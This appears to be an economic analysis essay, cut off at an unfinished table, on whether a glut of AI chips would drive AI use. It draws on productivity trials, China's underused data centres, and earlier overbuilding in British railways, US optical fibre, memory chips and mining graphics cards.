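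*No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) shows that business token use holds steady from Monday to Friday and drops sharply at the weekend. If suppliers were keeping chips busy with automatic features, or staff were leaving agents running over the weekend to raise their totals, we would expect a smaller drop. People at work evidently start most of the use, but the pattern would look the same if they were trying to meet a usage target.

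Customer service AI can be used both because it is useful and because it is put in front of people. Kharazian finds that support teams' share of the AI spending Ramp can assign to a department grew from 0.8 per cent in June to 13.3 per cent in October, possibly because they were installing chatbots. The company that pays for a chatbot may save on staff, but customers who wanted to speak to a person didn't choose it, and spending data don't measure what they think of it.

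### Does AI help the people who use it?

Executives have seen little benefit so far. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years, though on average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. McKinsey's respondents were more positive, and 37 per cent credited AI with some improvement in their organisation's operating profit. Neither survey shows what would have happened without AI, and most of the period they cover predates this year's much stronger models.

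Randomised trials can show whether AI is useful. METR, an independent AI evaluation group, published one in July 2025 in which 16 experienced open-source programmers completed 246 tasks in software they knew well. METR decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The trial was small and its tools are now long out of date, but willing use should not be treated as proof of usefulness, since these programmers liked AI and were wrong about its effect on their speed.

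A larger trial tested an assistant built into software people already used. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covers 7,137 office workers at 66 firms, some of whom were chosen at random to receive Microsoft's Copilot. About 80 per cent of those given it used it. In the second half of the six-month trial, those users spent two hours less on email each week. The trial found no change in the amount or type of work they did, so the firms gained little that they could measure. Several of the researchers worked for Microsoft. The firms had also volunteered, which may be why a much larger share of staff used Copilot than the leaked memo would suggest.

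In a second trial, which METR began later in 2025, many programmers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, even though METR was paying them for their time. Nobody had bundled AI with those tasks or set the programmers a token target. The results suggested that AI now made the programmers faster, but METR considered the estimate unreliable because the tasks on which AI helped most were probably missing from the trial.

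## What happened in China when data centres were built before the customers came?

China is a better test than the US of how people respond to a large surplus of AI hardware, because US cloud companies had more customers than chips for most of 2026. In 2023 and 2024, Chinese local governments, state firms and private newcomers set out to build hundreds of AI data centres, often without knowing who would rent them. If idle hardware pushes AI into use, it should have done so there.

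### Who built the centres, and why

In 2022 the central government launched Eastern Data, Western Compute, a project to concentrate data centres in the west, where energy is cheaper, to serve eastern cities. According to Reuters (2025), the building boom began with that project. ChatGPT's release late that year gave builders another reason to build. According to Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?*, builders announced more than 500 data-centre projects between late 2023 and early 2024. Reuters searched government procurement documents and found 24.7 billion yuan ($3.4 billion) of state investment in such centres in 2024, ten times as much as in 2023.

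Officials also had targets to meet. The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, from China's industry ministry (MIIT), set them for each year from 2023 to 2025. According to Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, the central government wanted China to be able to supply its own computing power. Local officials can't easily demonstrate progress towards that goal, so their superiors judge them by the money they invest in data centres and the capacity they install, whereas a company running a data centre looks at the chip-hours it sells.

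Many investors also expected the government and state firms to become their customers, a project manager at a server company told Reuters. Construction grants and vouchers for computing time attracted others who knew little about the industry, according to Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026).

Guo's *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (2026) divides the data centres' owners into four groups. State telecoms companies have 28 per cent of the market, public cloud companies such as Alibaba 25 per cent, and specialist computing providers 22 per cent, which leaves about a quarter for platforms owned by local governments. The telecoms companies are profitable overall and the cloud companies are close to profitable. Most of the idle capacity belongs to the local platforms and the smaller specialists.

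Idle chips slowed the building but didn't stop it. Reuters found more than 100 cancelled projects in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in 2023. But the state-run *Science and Technology Daily*, quoted in Irene and Nick's *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, counted nearly 150 AI data centres in operation in late 2024. By June 2026 the official count was over 500, with almost 400 more planned or under construction. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes Shatian, a small coastal town that plans to spend 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion) on a computing park on a barren island.

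### How much stood idle?

In March 2025 MIT Technology Review, citing Chinese news outlets, reported that as much as 80 per cent of China's newly built computing capacity was unused. JPMorgan later repeated an estimate that up to 80 per cent of China's data centres might be idle. Huxiu's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) objects that this estimate mixes AI data centres with ordinary ones that host websites and company records. Reuters, citing four unnamed sources, estimated that 20 to 30 per cent of capacity was in use.

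Tencent Cloud's Zhang Jin explained in 2026 how he arrived at a similar figure of 30 per cent:

useful output = rated capacity × efficiency × load

Zhang put average efficiency, meaning how fast the chips run compared with their specification, at 0.6, and load, meaning how busy they are, at 0.5. Multiplying the two gives 30 per cent, and Huxiu's July article on his speech concluded that 70 of every 100 yuan spent on computing was wasted. But that 70 yuan includes losses from slow chips as well as idle ones. A centre that kept its chips busy around the clock at average efficiency would still score only 60 per cent.

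Chinese newspapers most often quote a utilisation rate of 36.8 per cent, from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. CAICT counted about 3.8 billion accelerator-hours on offer in 2025, of which users took 1.4 billion. The hours on offer equal 434,000 accelerators running all year, but Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives the official capacity at the end of 2025 as 1.59 million petaflops (a measure of computing speed), equivalent to roughly 1.6 million H100s. CAICT therefore seems to have counted only part of the country's capacity. If it left out much of what the big internet companies run for themselves, the true national rate was higher.

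The 36.8 per cent figure is also out of date. Economic Daily's *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026), published in November, and Guo both present it as the current rate, but neither gives a separate figure for 2026.

Averages matter less here than the differences between centres. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) found that load varied widely, especially at centres built by local governments or state platforms. Guo gives these ranges for the share of capacity in use:

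| Type of centre | Share in use |
|---|---|
| Large clusters of about 10,000 accelerators | 25–40% |
| The best centres with about 1,000 accelerators | 60–85% |
| Most state-owned and western centres of that size | 25–45% |

The large clusters have customers on long contracts, and most of their racks are full, so their low figures probably reflect how those customers use the chips. That isn't true of the worst centres. *Science and Technology Daily* described one, more than 20 kilometres outside a western city, that had filled less than half its racks and used less than 30 per cent of its installed servers. Less than 15 per cent of its planned capacity was therefore in use, while it cost more than 30 million yuan ($4.4 million) a year to operate.

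### Why low prices didn't fill the centres

MIT Technology Review reported that the monthly rent for a server with eight H100s had fallen from about 180,000 yuan at the peak to 75,000. That is about 13 yuan, or $1.80, an hour for each chip, close to the US price for a one-year contract at the time. But lower rents fill idle chips only if renters see them as a substitute for the chips they already use, and in China renters often didn't.

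Chips were the biggest obstacle. US export controls limit which Nvidia chips Chinese companies can buy, so many centres installed Chinese ones, sometimes from several makers. Most developers write their software for Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, and moving it to another chip takes engineers' time. If the move costs a company 300,000 yuan and the company needs 20,000 chip-hours, it adds 15 yuan to the cost of each hour. An H100 rents for less than that, so the company would turn down the other chip even if it were free. Guo reports that centres with Nvidia or Huawei chips are running almost full, while most of those with smaller brands are idle. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, also blames incompatible software, along with poor coordination between owners and users.

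Distance is a weaker explanation, although Chinese commentators often give it. By Guo's figures, the west has about a third of the country's AI computing capacity but only 11 per cent of the demand. Data from some sites take up to 100 milliseconds to reach Shanghai, which is too slow for a self-driving car. But that delay hardly matters when a chatbot takes several seconds to answer, and it matters even less when training a model. A shortage of skilled staff probably did more harm. Irene and Nick cite a 2021 report that found 87.5 per cent of China's data-centre workers in the north, east and south. Cheap power couldn't make up for this, since they put electricity at only about 5 per cent of a large AI data centre's cost over three years. Some inland sites have still done very well. Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, which has cheap power and is close to Beijing, has attracted large technology companies.

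Many builders had also expected customers to train their own models. Sixth Tone reports that 144 companies registered large language models in 2024, but only about a tenth were still investing heavily in training after DeepSeek released a cheap model that anyone could adapt. DeepSeek can't be the whole explanation, because Data Center Knowledge's *China’s Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* was already describing idle servers and closed centres in 2024. According to CAICT, most local centres were badly placed even before DeepSeek's release because they were far smaller than the cluster of about 10,000 accelerators needed to train a leading model. They were big enough for inference, but inference customers wanted working software and technical support, which many owners couldn't provide.

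Guo compares those owners to property developers who put up a building and wait for tenants. Economic Daily describes a centre whose staff didn't know the underlying software well and had long left most of its capacity unused. When the manufacturer sent engineers to tune the system, the share in use rose above 80 per cent. The chips had worked all along and tuning was enough to raise their use, so neither demand nor distance can have been the main problem there.

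### What did the authorities do to create use?

The government first responded by restricting new building. China's state planner, the National Development and Reform Commission, reviewed the whole sector in early 2025 and scrutinised projects planned after 20 March more closely. It also banned local governments from taking part in small projects. A source told Reuters that the planner wanted to require new projects to have signed purchase agreements for their computing power and to meet a minimum rate of use. It also aimed to get at least 60 per cent of data centres online by the end of the year. An earlier plan, for 2021 to 2023, had set a goal for raising use, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*.

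A second measure was to connect the centres so that a customer anywhere could rent spare chips. CAICT's Chen Yili said the government was aiming for standard connections between public computing centres nationwide by 2028. According to Guo, the network already includes 578 pools of computing power in 31 provinces, but chips from different makers are much less efficient when combined.

To bring in users directly, cities give companies vouchers that pay part of the cost of renting a data centre's computing power. FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) traces them to guidance that the state planner issued after a meeting in December 2023. At least 17 cities had promised them, typically for $140,000 to $280,000 each, according to OODAloop's *China offers AI computing ‘vouchers’ to its underpowered start-ups*. In some cities they cover up to 80 per cent of the rent (Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes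 AI computing for small domestic companies* lists seven places that offer them). Shenzhen's scheme is worth 500 million yuan a year and pays up to half the rent, or 60 per cent for start-ups (News Minimalist's *Chinese cities launch subsidies to enhance access to AI computing power*).

Even a large voucher scheme fills few idle chips. Shenzhen's 500 million yuan of vouchers cover half the rent, so they support 1 billion yuan of rentals, or about 77 million chip-hours at 13 yuan an hour. That is 3 per cent of the 2.4 billion hours that CAICT found unused in 2025. The real effect would be smaller, because some companies would have rented chips anyway and others would have spent their vouchers on Nvidia chips that were already in demand. FPRI also considers the voucher schemes too small to do much. Vouchers could still help with the cost of moving to an unfamiliar chip if cities let companies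 spend them on engineers. In November 2026, Economic Daily was still recommending that cities subsidise users instead of builders.

The broadest measure is the "AI Plus" initiative, which aims to spread AI through every part of the economy. *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* (Kong and Li, 2026) traces it to the government's 2024 work report. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued detailed guidance in August 2025. A Peking University report quotes its aim of reshaping how people work and live. The guidance set adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Targets like these reward officials for reporting wide use, regardless of its value. Token leaderboards created a similar incentive at some US companies.

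No published study separates the initiative's effect from growth that was already under way. China's daily token use rose from about 100 billion in early 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026, and much of that rise would have happened without the initiative as chatbots and agents improved.

### Did the idle centres fill up?

Some customers did come, and demand was the main reason. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that almost no cards in its cloud were idle. Economic Daily reports that a leading model company stopped accepting new subscribers because it was close to its limit. Guo notes that some high-end accelerators have kept 70 per cent of their original price after five years, a far larger share than second-hand A100s have. These are signs of a shortage, but only of chips that developers already use.

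Export controls have made that shortage worse. Huxiu estimates that SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, can make about 2.6 million AI chips a year on its most advanced production line, while buyers want at least 4.2 million Chinese AI chips. Large Chinese companies have therefore rented chips abroad, even though hundreds of data centres at home had room. Investment in data centres in Johor, Malaysia, has reached $49 billion, about a third of it Chinese. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, expect the capacity that Chinese hyperscalers lease abroad to double between 2026 and 2029. That forecast may now be too high, because since November the US has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Some of the demand could return to China, where the companies would have more reason to adapt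 their software to Chinese chips.

Tuning worked at the centre that Economic Daily described, but one success doesn't show how many others could repeat it. Price cuts have done less. Guo describes a price war among centres with fewer than 500 accelerators, most of which are still losing money. Everlyn and colleagues find that builders are adding and filling AI data centres very quickly while vacancy elsewhere stays high. Zheng Zheng, who manages a Shanghai computing company, said at a conference in November that "Surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time" (quoted in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026)). At the same conference, a Tencent manager said that demand was growing three times as fast as supply. Tencent sells computing power, so he may have an interest in overstating demand. Even if he is right, fast growth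 won't help the owner of a chip that customers' software doesn't run on.

### Would private builders repeat it?

China's idle data centres count against the strong version of the supply-push claim. Owners had already spent the money, officials wanted the chips used, and cities covered part of the cost, yet much of the capacity produced no AI use. The people who chose the sites and chips answered to officials who rewarded construction, so they had little reason to ask what customers needed. They also lost little when a centre stood empty, because public money had paid for much of it.

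This kind of waste is less likely at hyperscalers and neoclouds in the US. Most sign customers before they build, their engineers know how to run the equipment, and their shareholders or lenders lose money when chips sit idle. They also mostly buy chips that developers already know how to use.

China's experience overstates how likely idle chips are in the US, but that last difference means it probably understates how far a US glut would push AI deployment. Customers could switch to the surplus chips without rewriting their software, so a price cut would put them to use far more easily than it did in western China. Contracts wouldn't prevent a glut if the customers who signed them were as wrong about demand as the Chinese officials were, and some US builders, such as SpaceX, are adding capacity without contracts.

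## What happened to use after earlier hardware booms?

Customers couldn't easily use most of China's idle accelerators. Earlier hardware booms in Britain and the US mostly produced working equipment that people wanted at some price, so they are a closer guide to what a US glut might do. Useful cases include British railways in the 1840s, American optical fibre in the late 1990s, memory chips, and the graphics cards that cryptocurrency miners bought. For each, we can ask what companies built, how prices and use changed, how long the capacity took to fill, and who lost money.

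### British railways in the 1840s

Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in 1843. After good harvests in that year and the next, railway companies carried more traffic and paid higher dividends, and promoters rushed to build more lines. They needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell. Parliament approved 91 miles in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) gives these figures and the investment, mileage and revenue in the table. The passenger counts, which include Ireland, come from *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain* (Campbell and Turner, 2015).

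| Year | Investment (£ million) | Miles in service | Revenue per mile (£) | Passengers (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1842 | 5.4 | 1,939 | | 24.5 |
| 1845 | 13.1 | 2,441 | 2,499 | 33.8 |
| 1846 | 30.0 | 3,036 | 2,470 | 43.8 |
| 1847 | 43.9 | 3,945 | 2,129 | 51.4 |
| 1848 | 33.1 | 5,345 | 1,833 | 58.0 |
| 1849 | 24.8 | 6,032 | 1,890 | 60.4 |
| 1850 | 13.1 | 6,621 | 1,918 | 66.8 |
| 1855 | 11.3 | 8,280 | 2,476 | |
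| 1860 | 10.9 | 10,433 | 2,530 | |

Railway investment peaked in 1847 at about 7 per cent of Britain's GDP. The $777 billion that Vanguard expects hyperscalers to spend in 2026 is about 2.5 per cent of US GDP, and they spend some of it abroad.

Railway shares peaked in August 1845, spending peaked two years later, and companies added the most new track in 1848. Construction usually began about a year after Parliament's approval and then took several years. By 1850 shareholders had lost their enthusiasm, but companies still invested as much as they had in 1845. Odlyzko explains that the companies had already spent so much that finishing a line for a small return seemed better than abandoning it for nothing. Owners keep a chip running when its rent is below full cost for the same reason.

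Fares fell as the network grew. On the established companies' lines, the average first-class fare dropped from 2.6 to 2.2 pence a mile between 1843 and 1850, and the third-class fare from 1.2 to 0.9. Competition caused some of the fall. Campbell and Turner digitised the timetables and worked out, for each stretch of line, whether passengers could have gone another way. Passengers had no alternative on 72 per cent of the established companies' routes in 1843, but on only 32 per cent by 1850. An act of 1844 also contributed by requiring companies to run at least one train a day at a penny a mile.

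The number of railway passengers rose by 173 per cent between 1842 and 1850, but the network tripled in length, so there were about a tenth fewer passengers per mile of track. Passenger revenue only doubled, while goods revenue grew to three and a half times its 1842 level. Many of the new lines served smaller places. The typical district that got its first station between 1843 and 1850 had about 21,000 people, compared with 28,000 for districts that already had one.

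If revenue per mile is a fair measure of how full the railways were, they took about 11 years to fill. Revenue per mile fell by 27 per cent from 1845 to 1848 and did not pass its 1845 level until 1856. By then consumer prices were about 5 per cent higher and wholesale prices more than 40 per cent higher, so it took even longer to recover after inflation. Odlyzko's *The Railway Mania* (2012) gives a different series, in which revenue per mile starts higher and falls by 40 per cent between 1845 and 1850.

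Shareholders bore the losses. Promoters of the new railway lines had typically promised to build for £20,000 a mile and bring in annual revenue of £2,000 a mile, or 10 per cent of the cost. According to Odlyzko, the lines cost 50 to 100 per cent more than that to build and mostly brought in £1,000 to £1,500 a mile. Annual revenue was therefore 2.5 to 5 per cent of what the lines had cost, before paying for coal and staff.

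Older companies lost money on their extensions too. In 1850 the York and North Midland Railway earned 10.1 per cent on the shareholders' money in its original network and lost 0.3 per cent on their money in the extensions it had added in the boom. The novelist Charlotte Brontë, who owned shares in it, saw a £50 share rise to £120 and then fall to £20 by the end of 1849.

Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, found few naive investors in the lists of people who had put up the capital, although historians once blamed such investors for the mania. Merchants provided 31 per cent of the money, and clergymen and women only about 1 per cent. About a quarter of members of Parliament had invested. Campbell and Turner's share index fell by 66 per cent between August 1845 and April 1850, so business experience did not prevent a very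 large collective mistake.

Campbell and Turner think profitable railways had to join in because rivals would otherwise have built the same lines. They estimate that if the established companies had neither merged nor expanded, they would on average have had no outside competitor on 46 per cent of their routes in 1850. With mergers alone, the figure would have been 55 per cent. The companies did both, and the actual figure was 66 per cent. Larger companies also earned more on each pound of capital.

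This comparison assumes that someone would have built the new lines anyway. McCartney (2024), in *Managerial Failure in early Victorian Britain*, disputes that, arguing that the established companies began the expansion and carried out most of it. If he is right, they were defending themselves in a race they had started. The same doubt applies to hyperscalers that say they can't risk falling behind.

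### How delays turn a shortage into a glut

An industry can build far too much capacity even when nobody expects demand to grow, if new capacity takes years to arrive. Suppose an industry has 100 units of capacity and that demand, at a price equal to full cost, jumps to 120 and stays there. A new unit takes three years to build. At the start of each year, companies order enough to fill the current shortage, without counting what is already under construction.

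1. In years one, two and three, companies see a shortage of 20 units and order 20 each time. High prices seem to confirm that they are right.
2. In year four, the first 20 units open. Capacity reaches 120, the shortage ends and companies stop ordering.
3. In years five and six, the other 40 units open because companies have already paid for most of the work. Capacity is now 160 and demand at full cost is still 120.
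4. To fill the extra units, owners cut prices. At an elasticity of 0.5, the price falls to 56 per cent of full cost, and at 1.1 to 77 per cent.
5. Nobody builds again until demand has grown by a third. Demand that grows by 20 per cent a year takes about 19 months to do that, and demand that grows by 5 per cent takes almost six years. After that a new shortage can begin, and the three-year delay applies again.

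If building took one year instead of three, the same companies would order 20 units once and there would be no glut. The delay causes the overshoot because prices stay high for years after companies have ordered enough.

Copied forecasts make the overshoot larger. When companies forecast demand independently, some guess too high and others too low, so much of the error cancels out, but none of it cancels when they all use the same forecast. Companies may also each plan to win the same customers. In the example, if two rivals each ordered enough to fill the whole gap, capacity would reach 220 instead of 160.

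Companies could avoid overbuilding by adding up everything under construction. Railway investors could do this in the 1840s because Parliament published its approvals, but they had reason to hope that other lines would fail to raise money or that passengers would prefer theirs. Current returns were not a reliable guide either. Railway dividends rose from 4.7 per cent of the shares' face value in 1843 to 7.0 per cent in 1847, the year spending peaked, then fell to 2.7 per cent by the end of 1850. Very high accelerator rents in 2026 are therefore evidence of a current shortage, but they don't rule out a glut in 2028.

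### American optical fibre, 1996 to 2002

*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) attributes the boom in network building that began in 1997 to changes in technology and regulation, which also made market forecasts very uncertain. New companies laid optical fibre cables between US cities, often next to one another.

The companies shared a forecast that turned out to be badly wrong. Executives at WorldCom, whose UUNET division ran the largest internet network, repeatedly told audiences that traffic was doubling every 100 days. That had been roughly true in 1995 and 1996. In *Growth of the Internet*, Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), then at AT&T Labs, estimated that traffic on the US backbone, the long-distance core of the network, rose from 16 terabytes (trillion bytes) in December 1994 to about 1,500 in December 1996, a doubling about every 112 days. After that,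 traffic only about doubled each year, reaching 2,500 to 4,000 terabytes in December 1997 and 20,000 to 35,000 in December 2000. Had it kept doubling every 100 days after 1997, it would have been more than 200 times its actual level by the end of 2000.

Coffman and Odlyzko say that plenty of evidence was always available but hardly anyone cared to look. They had already reported the slower rate in their first paper, written in early 1998.

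Builders made a further mistake by applying the internet's growth rate to all telecommunications. Odlyzko, in *What caused the telecom crash*, estimates that the internet made up only a tenth of the bandwidth of US long-distance networks at the end of 1997. Voice calls made up 45 per cent and were growing by 10 per cent a year, and companies' private data lines made up another 45 per cent and were growing by 40 per cent a year. Total demand four years later, as a multiple of its 1997 level, was therefore

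0.45 × 1.1⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.10 × 2⁴ ≈ 4.

Over the same four years, potential capacity rose about 500-fold while demand rose fourfold. Companies increased the length of installed fibre fivefold, and new equipment raised what each strand could carry about a hundredfold by sending many colours of light down it, each carrying its own data.

In *Bandwidth price collapse*, Beckert (2002), then research director at TeleGeography, a telecoms research firm, reported that bandwidth prices on most routes had fallen by more than 90 per cent in two to three years. Many companies had planned for steep price cuts, but not for cuts this deep. Some cities had as many as 20 wholesale suppliers. Companies that built later had cheaper equipment and undercut the earlier ones, which then matched their prices. Others sold below cost because they had debts to pay. In October 2001 one carrier was offering long-term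 rights to a circuit across the Pacific for $1 million to $1.5 million, well below what Beckert estimated it had cost to provide.

The bank Merrill Lynch estimated that only about 3 per cent of the fibre capacity was in use. An undated TeleGeography estimate, which Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* reports, is 1 per cent, because only 10 per cent of the fibres carried any traffic and only 10 per cent of the channels in those fibres were switched on.

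These percentages exaggerate the glut, as some people in the industry argued at the time. When Lightwave's *Up and down with the analysts* asked Merrill Lynch's analysts about their 3 per cent figure, they stood by it but not by many of the conclusions others drew from it. Because digging the trench is expensive and extra strands cost little, a sensible company lays far more than it needs. It also needs spare capacity for busy hours. According to Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?*, planners generally add equipment once peak use reaches 70 per cent. Hogendorn's *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* (2004) also disagrees with the usual account. It separates companies that laid cable from those that swapped or leased it from each other, and concludes that the excess was in the swaps and leases.

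The telecoms crash hurt investors and suppliers badly but barely affected customers, who kept buying services. Noam (2006) estimated that the industry had more than $1 trillion of debt worldwide and that its shares had lost $4 trillion in value. Network operators such as Global Crossing, Williams and 360networks went bankrupt, and equipment makers lost most of their orders when construction stopped. Odlyzko points out, however, that telecoms companies' total revenue from services was still rising during the crash.

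If potential capacity rose 500 times and demand four times, demand had to grow another 125-fold to fill the cables, which would take about seven years if it doubled each year. Slower growth would have taken longer, and better equipment kept raising how much each strand could carry. Video streaming and cloud computing eventually provided most of the traffic. YouTube began in 2005 and Netflix started streaming in 2007, by which time many households had broadband. During the boom, most of them had still been using telephone modems, which were too slow for streaming video however cheap the fibre between cities was.

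### Memory chips

Memory is a better comparison for accelerators than track or cable, because it ages quickly and its makers go through a boom and glut every few years. Kim and Lee's study of DRAM could not show what happened to memory use during those gluts, but the 2023 glut gives some idea.

The memory glut of 2022 and 2023 began with a shortage. During the pandemic, people bought computers to work from home, phone and computer makers ordered more memory than they needed in case it ran out, and memory makers expanded. A new factory takes two years or more to build and equip. In 2022 sales of phones and computers fell, and their makers used up the memory they had stored instead of ordering more. The contract price of a standard 8-gigabit DRAM chip fell from $4.10 in September 2021 to $1.30 in September 2023.

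That price cut of about two thirds did not make people use much more memory. Micron, the largest American maker, estimated that the industry's customers needed only about 5 per cent more DRAM in 2023, measured in bits, compared with usual growth of around 15 per cent a year. Some of the weakness came from customers using up old stock, so actual use probably grew faster than purchases. Still, the figures are evidence against the idea that a glut quickly leads to new use. Phone makers decide how much memory to put in a model long before it goes on sale, and cheaper memory persuades few people to buy a second phone.

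Memory makers took heavy losses. Micron's revenue halved in its 2023 financial year and it lost $5.8 billion, while SK Hynix had an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won (about $6 billion). Micron cut production by about 30 per cent, and the others made cuts too, although the simplest theory of sunk costs would suggest keeping factories full. Making chips uses up silicon wafers, chemicals and gases, so cutting output saves money. It also keeps unsold chips from piling up and lowering the price further. An accelerator owner saves much less by leaving chips idle, and can't store the unused hours to sell later.

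The glut was short, and SK Hynix and Micron were profitable again by early 2024. The AI boom created demand for high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that sit beside an accelerator, and each bit of it takes up about three times as much factory capacity as a bit of ordinary DRAM. Makers also had less new capacity to bring in because they had cut investment during the glut. A shortage followed, and by the end of 2025 the 8-gigabit chip that had sold for $1.30 cost more than $9. The shortage continued in 2026 and held back some new data centres.

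The spare memory capacity filled up within about a year, but low prices had little to do with it. Developers wanted accelerators because of what AI models could do, and would have wanted them even if ordinary memory had stayed at $4. The glut also made the next shortage worse, because companies that had just lost billions were slow to build in 2023.

### Graphics cards after mining

Until September 2022, people could earn money by running graphics cards for Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency. The cards guessed at solutions to a puzzle, and a miner's share of the new coins depended on their share of the guesses. By the end, the network was making about 900 trillion guesses a second. A mid-range gaming card made around 60 million, so the network's rate was equivalent to about 15 million such cards, though some miners used specialised machines.

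On 15 September 2022 Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining, and its miners' demand for graphics cards disappeared in a day. Miners had expected the switch, and the coin's price had been falling since late 2021, so second-hand cards had already lost much of their value. Their prices roughly halved over 2022. Nvidia's gaming revenue, which includes cards that miners bought, fell from $3.6 billion in the quarter to April to $1.6 billion in the quarter to October. The end of the pandemic gaming boom also contributed to the fall.

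Many miners moved their cards to smaller cryptocurrencies. These shared out a fixed number of new coins among miners, so the newcomers drove each card's earnings below the cost of its electricity, and many miners switched off their cards. Others sold their cards cheaply to gamers. Resales don't appear in manufacturers' figures, so it is hard to tell how much extra gaming resulted.

The end of Ethereum mining tested whether idle hardware would be put to a new use. OpenAI released ChatGPT 11 weeks later, and within months AI companies were struggling to get enough accelerators. Few of the millions of surplus mining cards were suitable, because most had only 8 to 12 gigabytes of memory, too little for a large model, and no fast way to connect to each other. CoreWeave, which began as an Ethereum miner, turned to renting out computing power before mining ended, but it built its AI business mainly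 on data-centre chips bought for the purpose. There can therefore be a glut of some chips and a shortage of others that look similar on paper, as in China.

### How much use did cheap capacity cause?

In each of these cases, use grew after the boom, though some of that growth would have happened anyway. We can't observe the 1840s without the overbuilding, but we can at least compare growth before and after it.

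Passenger numbers on British railways grew by 11 per cent a year from 1842 to 1845, before most of the new lines opened. At that rate, there would have been about 58 million passengers in 1850. There were actually 67 million, 16 per cent more. The comparison is crude, because traffic was recovering from a depression in the earlier years and went through another in 1848, and some of the new lines would have been built later even without a boom. But if it is roughly right, tripling the network and cutting fares by 15 to 25 per cent added much less to travel than the total growth of 173 per cent.

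The best direct evidence is from JANET, the network that connects British universities. In May 1998 its operator doubled the capacity of its link to the US from 45 to 90 megabits a second. Coffman and Odlyzko found from daily records that traffic from the US rose 20 per cent, from an average of 241 gigabytes a day in the week before the change to 288 gigabytes in the week of 3 to 9 June. Leaving out Mondays, one of which was a public holiday, the rise was 14 per cent. The share of the link in use fell from 52 to 31 per cent. A press release had made it sound as though traffic doubled at once, describing use of the new capacity as "brisk" and reporting that it had reached more than 80 megabits a second in the afternoons.

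The link had been slowing people down, and they used it more once it no longer did, but most of the new capacity stayed empty. Odlyzko found the same pattern elsewhere. Traffic on uncongested networks nearly doubled each year, about the same rate as on congested ones. How fast people take up new uses of a network seems to depend on how fast they learn about them and adapt to them, and extra capacity speeds this up only where a lack of capacity was holding them back.

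This evidence suggests that a glut of AI chips would give the largest boost to users whom scarcity had kept out, such as those who hit usage limits or couldn't rent a cluster in the spring of 2026. It would do much less for firms that had no use for AI at the old price. One difference from JANET should make the boost larger. An AI agent can take on more work as soon as someone pays for it, whereas a university's staff can download only so much in a day.

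Bankruptcy also has a slower effect, which a comparison of one week or even five years would miss. Beckert reported that new owners could buy a network out of bankruptcy for a tenth of what it cost to build, so they could profitably charge far less than a rival that was still paying off its debts. Cheap long-distance capacity probably helped the video and cloud companies of the following decade, but those companies also needed home broadband, cheaper servers and better software.

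### Does overbuilding always pay off later?

People who defend the AI boom often say that railways and fibre were overbuilt and investors lost money, but society got valuable infrastructure anyway. The economist Carlota Perez has a more developed theory, in which a period of financial excess installs a new technology's infrastructure and the economy learns to use it only in a later period. Wang and Chen (2026) use her theory to assess AI in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout*, though they call analogies with earlier booms "useful but dangerous".

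Of three British railway booms, in the mid-1830s, the 1840s and the 1860s, only the first rewarded its investors. It was about half the size of the 1840s boom. Share prices collapsed and critics said the railways would never pay, but a few years later the lines were earning good profits. Odlyzko argues that this experience misled investors in the 1840s, who had seen the sceptics proved wrong. The 1860s boom was about as large as that of the 1840s in real investment. It ruined many investors and enlarged the network inefficiently, and Odlyzko treats it as a counterexample to the idea that building too much always pays in the end.

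An overbuilt network can benefit its users even if its investors lose money. McCartney calls the railways of the 1840s socially beneficial even though profits collapsed, and he may well be right, because passengers and shippers got cheaper transport that shareholders had paid for. But the railways should be compared with a network built more slowly, which might have given passengers most of the same benefit for much less money. Many of the new lines ran beside existing ones, and Parliament had disbanded the board that was meant to plan a national system.

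The railways and cables that people cite are also a biased sample, because they are the ones that survived. Between 1844 and 1847 Parliament approved about 9,400 miles of railway, but by 1855 the network had grown by only about 6,100 miles. Most of the least promising lines never opened, so the ones we can observe are better than the average planned line. Some of the lines that opened never did well. The East Anglian Railway had expected revenue of £1,070 a mile but was earning £687 in 1855, after several years of operation. Britain closed about a third of its network in the 1960s and 1970s, mostly lightly used rural lines.

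Other technologies never found many users. Coffman and Odlyzko list several that the telecoms industry confidently promoted, including video telephones, which the public repeatedly rejected over four decades, and ISDN, a digital telephone line for data that remained a niche product. If we leave out such failures and count only the networks that people still use, it will look as if demand always arrives.

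### Long-lived and short-lived hardware

Surplus hardware can pay off late only if it stays useful until demand catches up. The table compares each kind of hardware's useful life with the time demand took to catch up.

| Hardware | Useful life | Time for demand to catch up |
|---|---|---|
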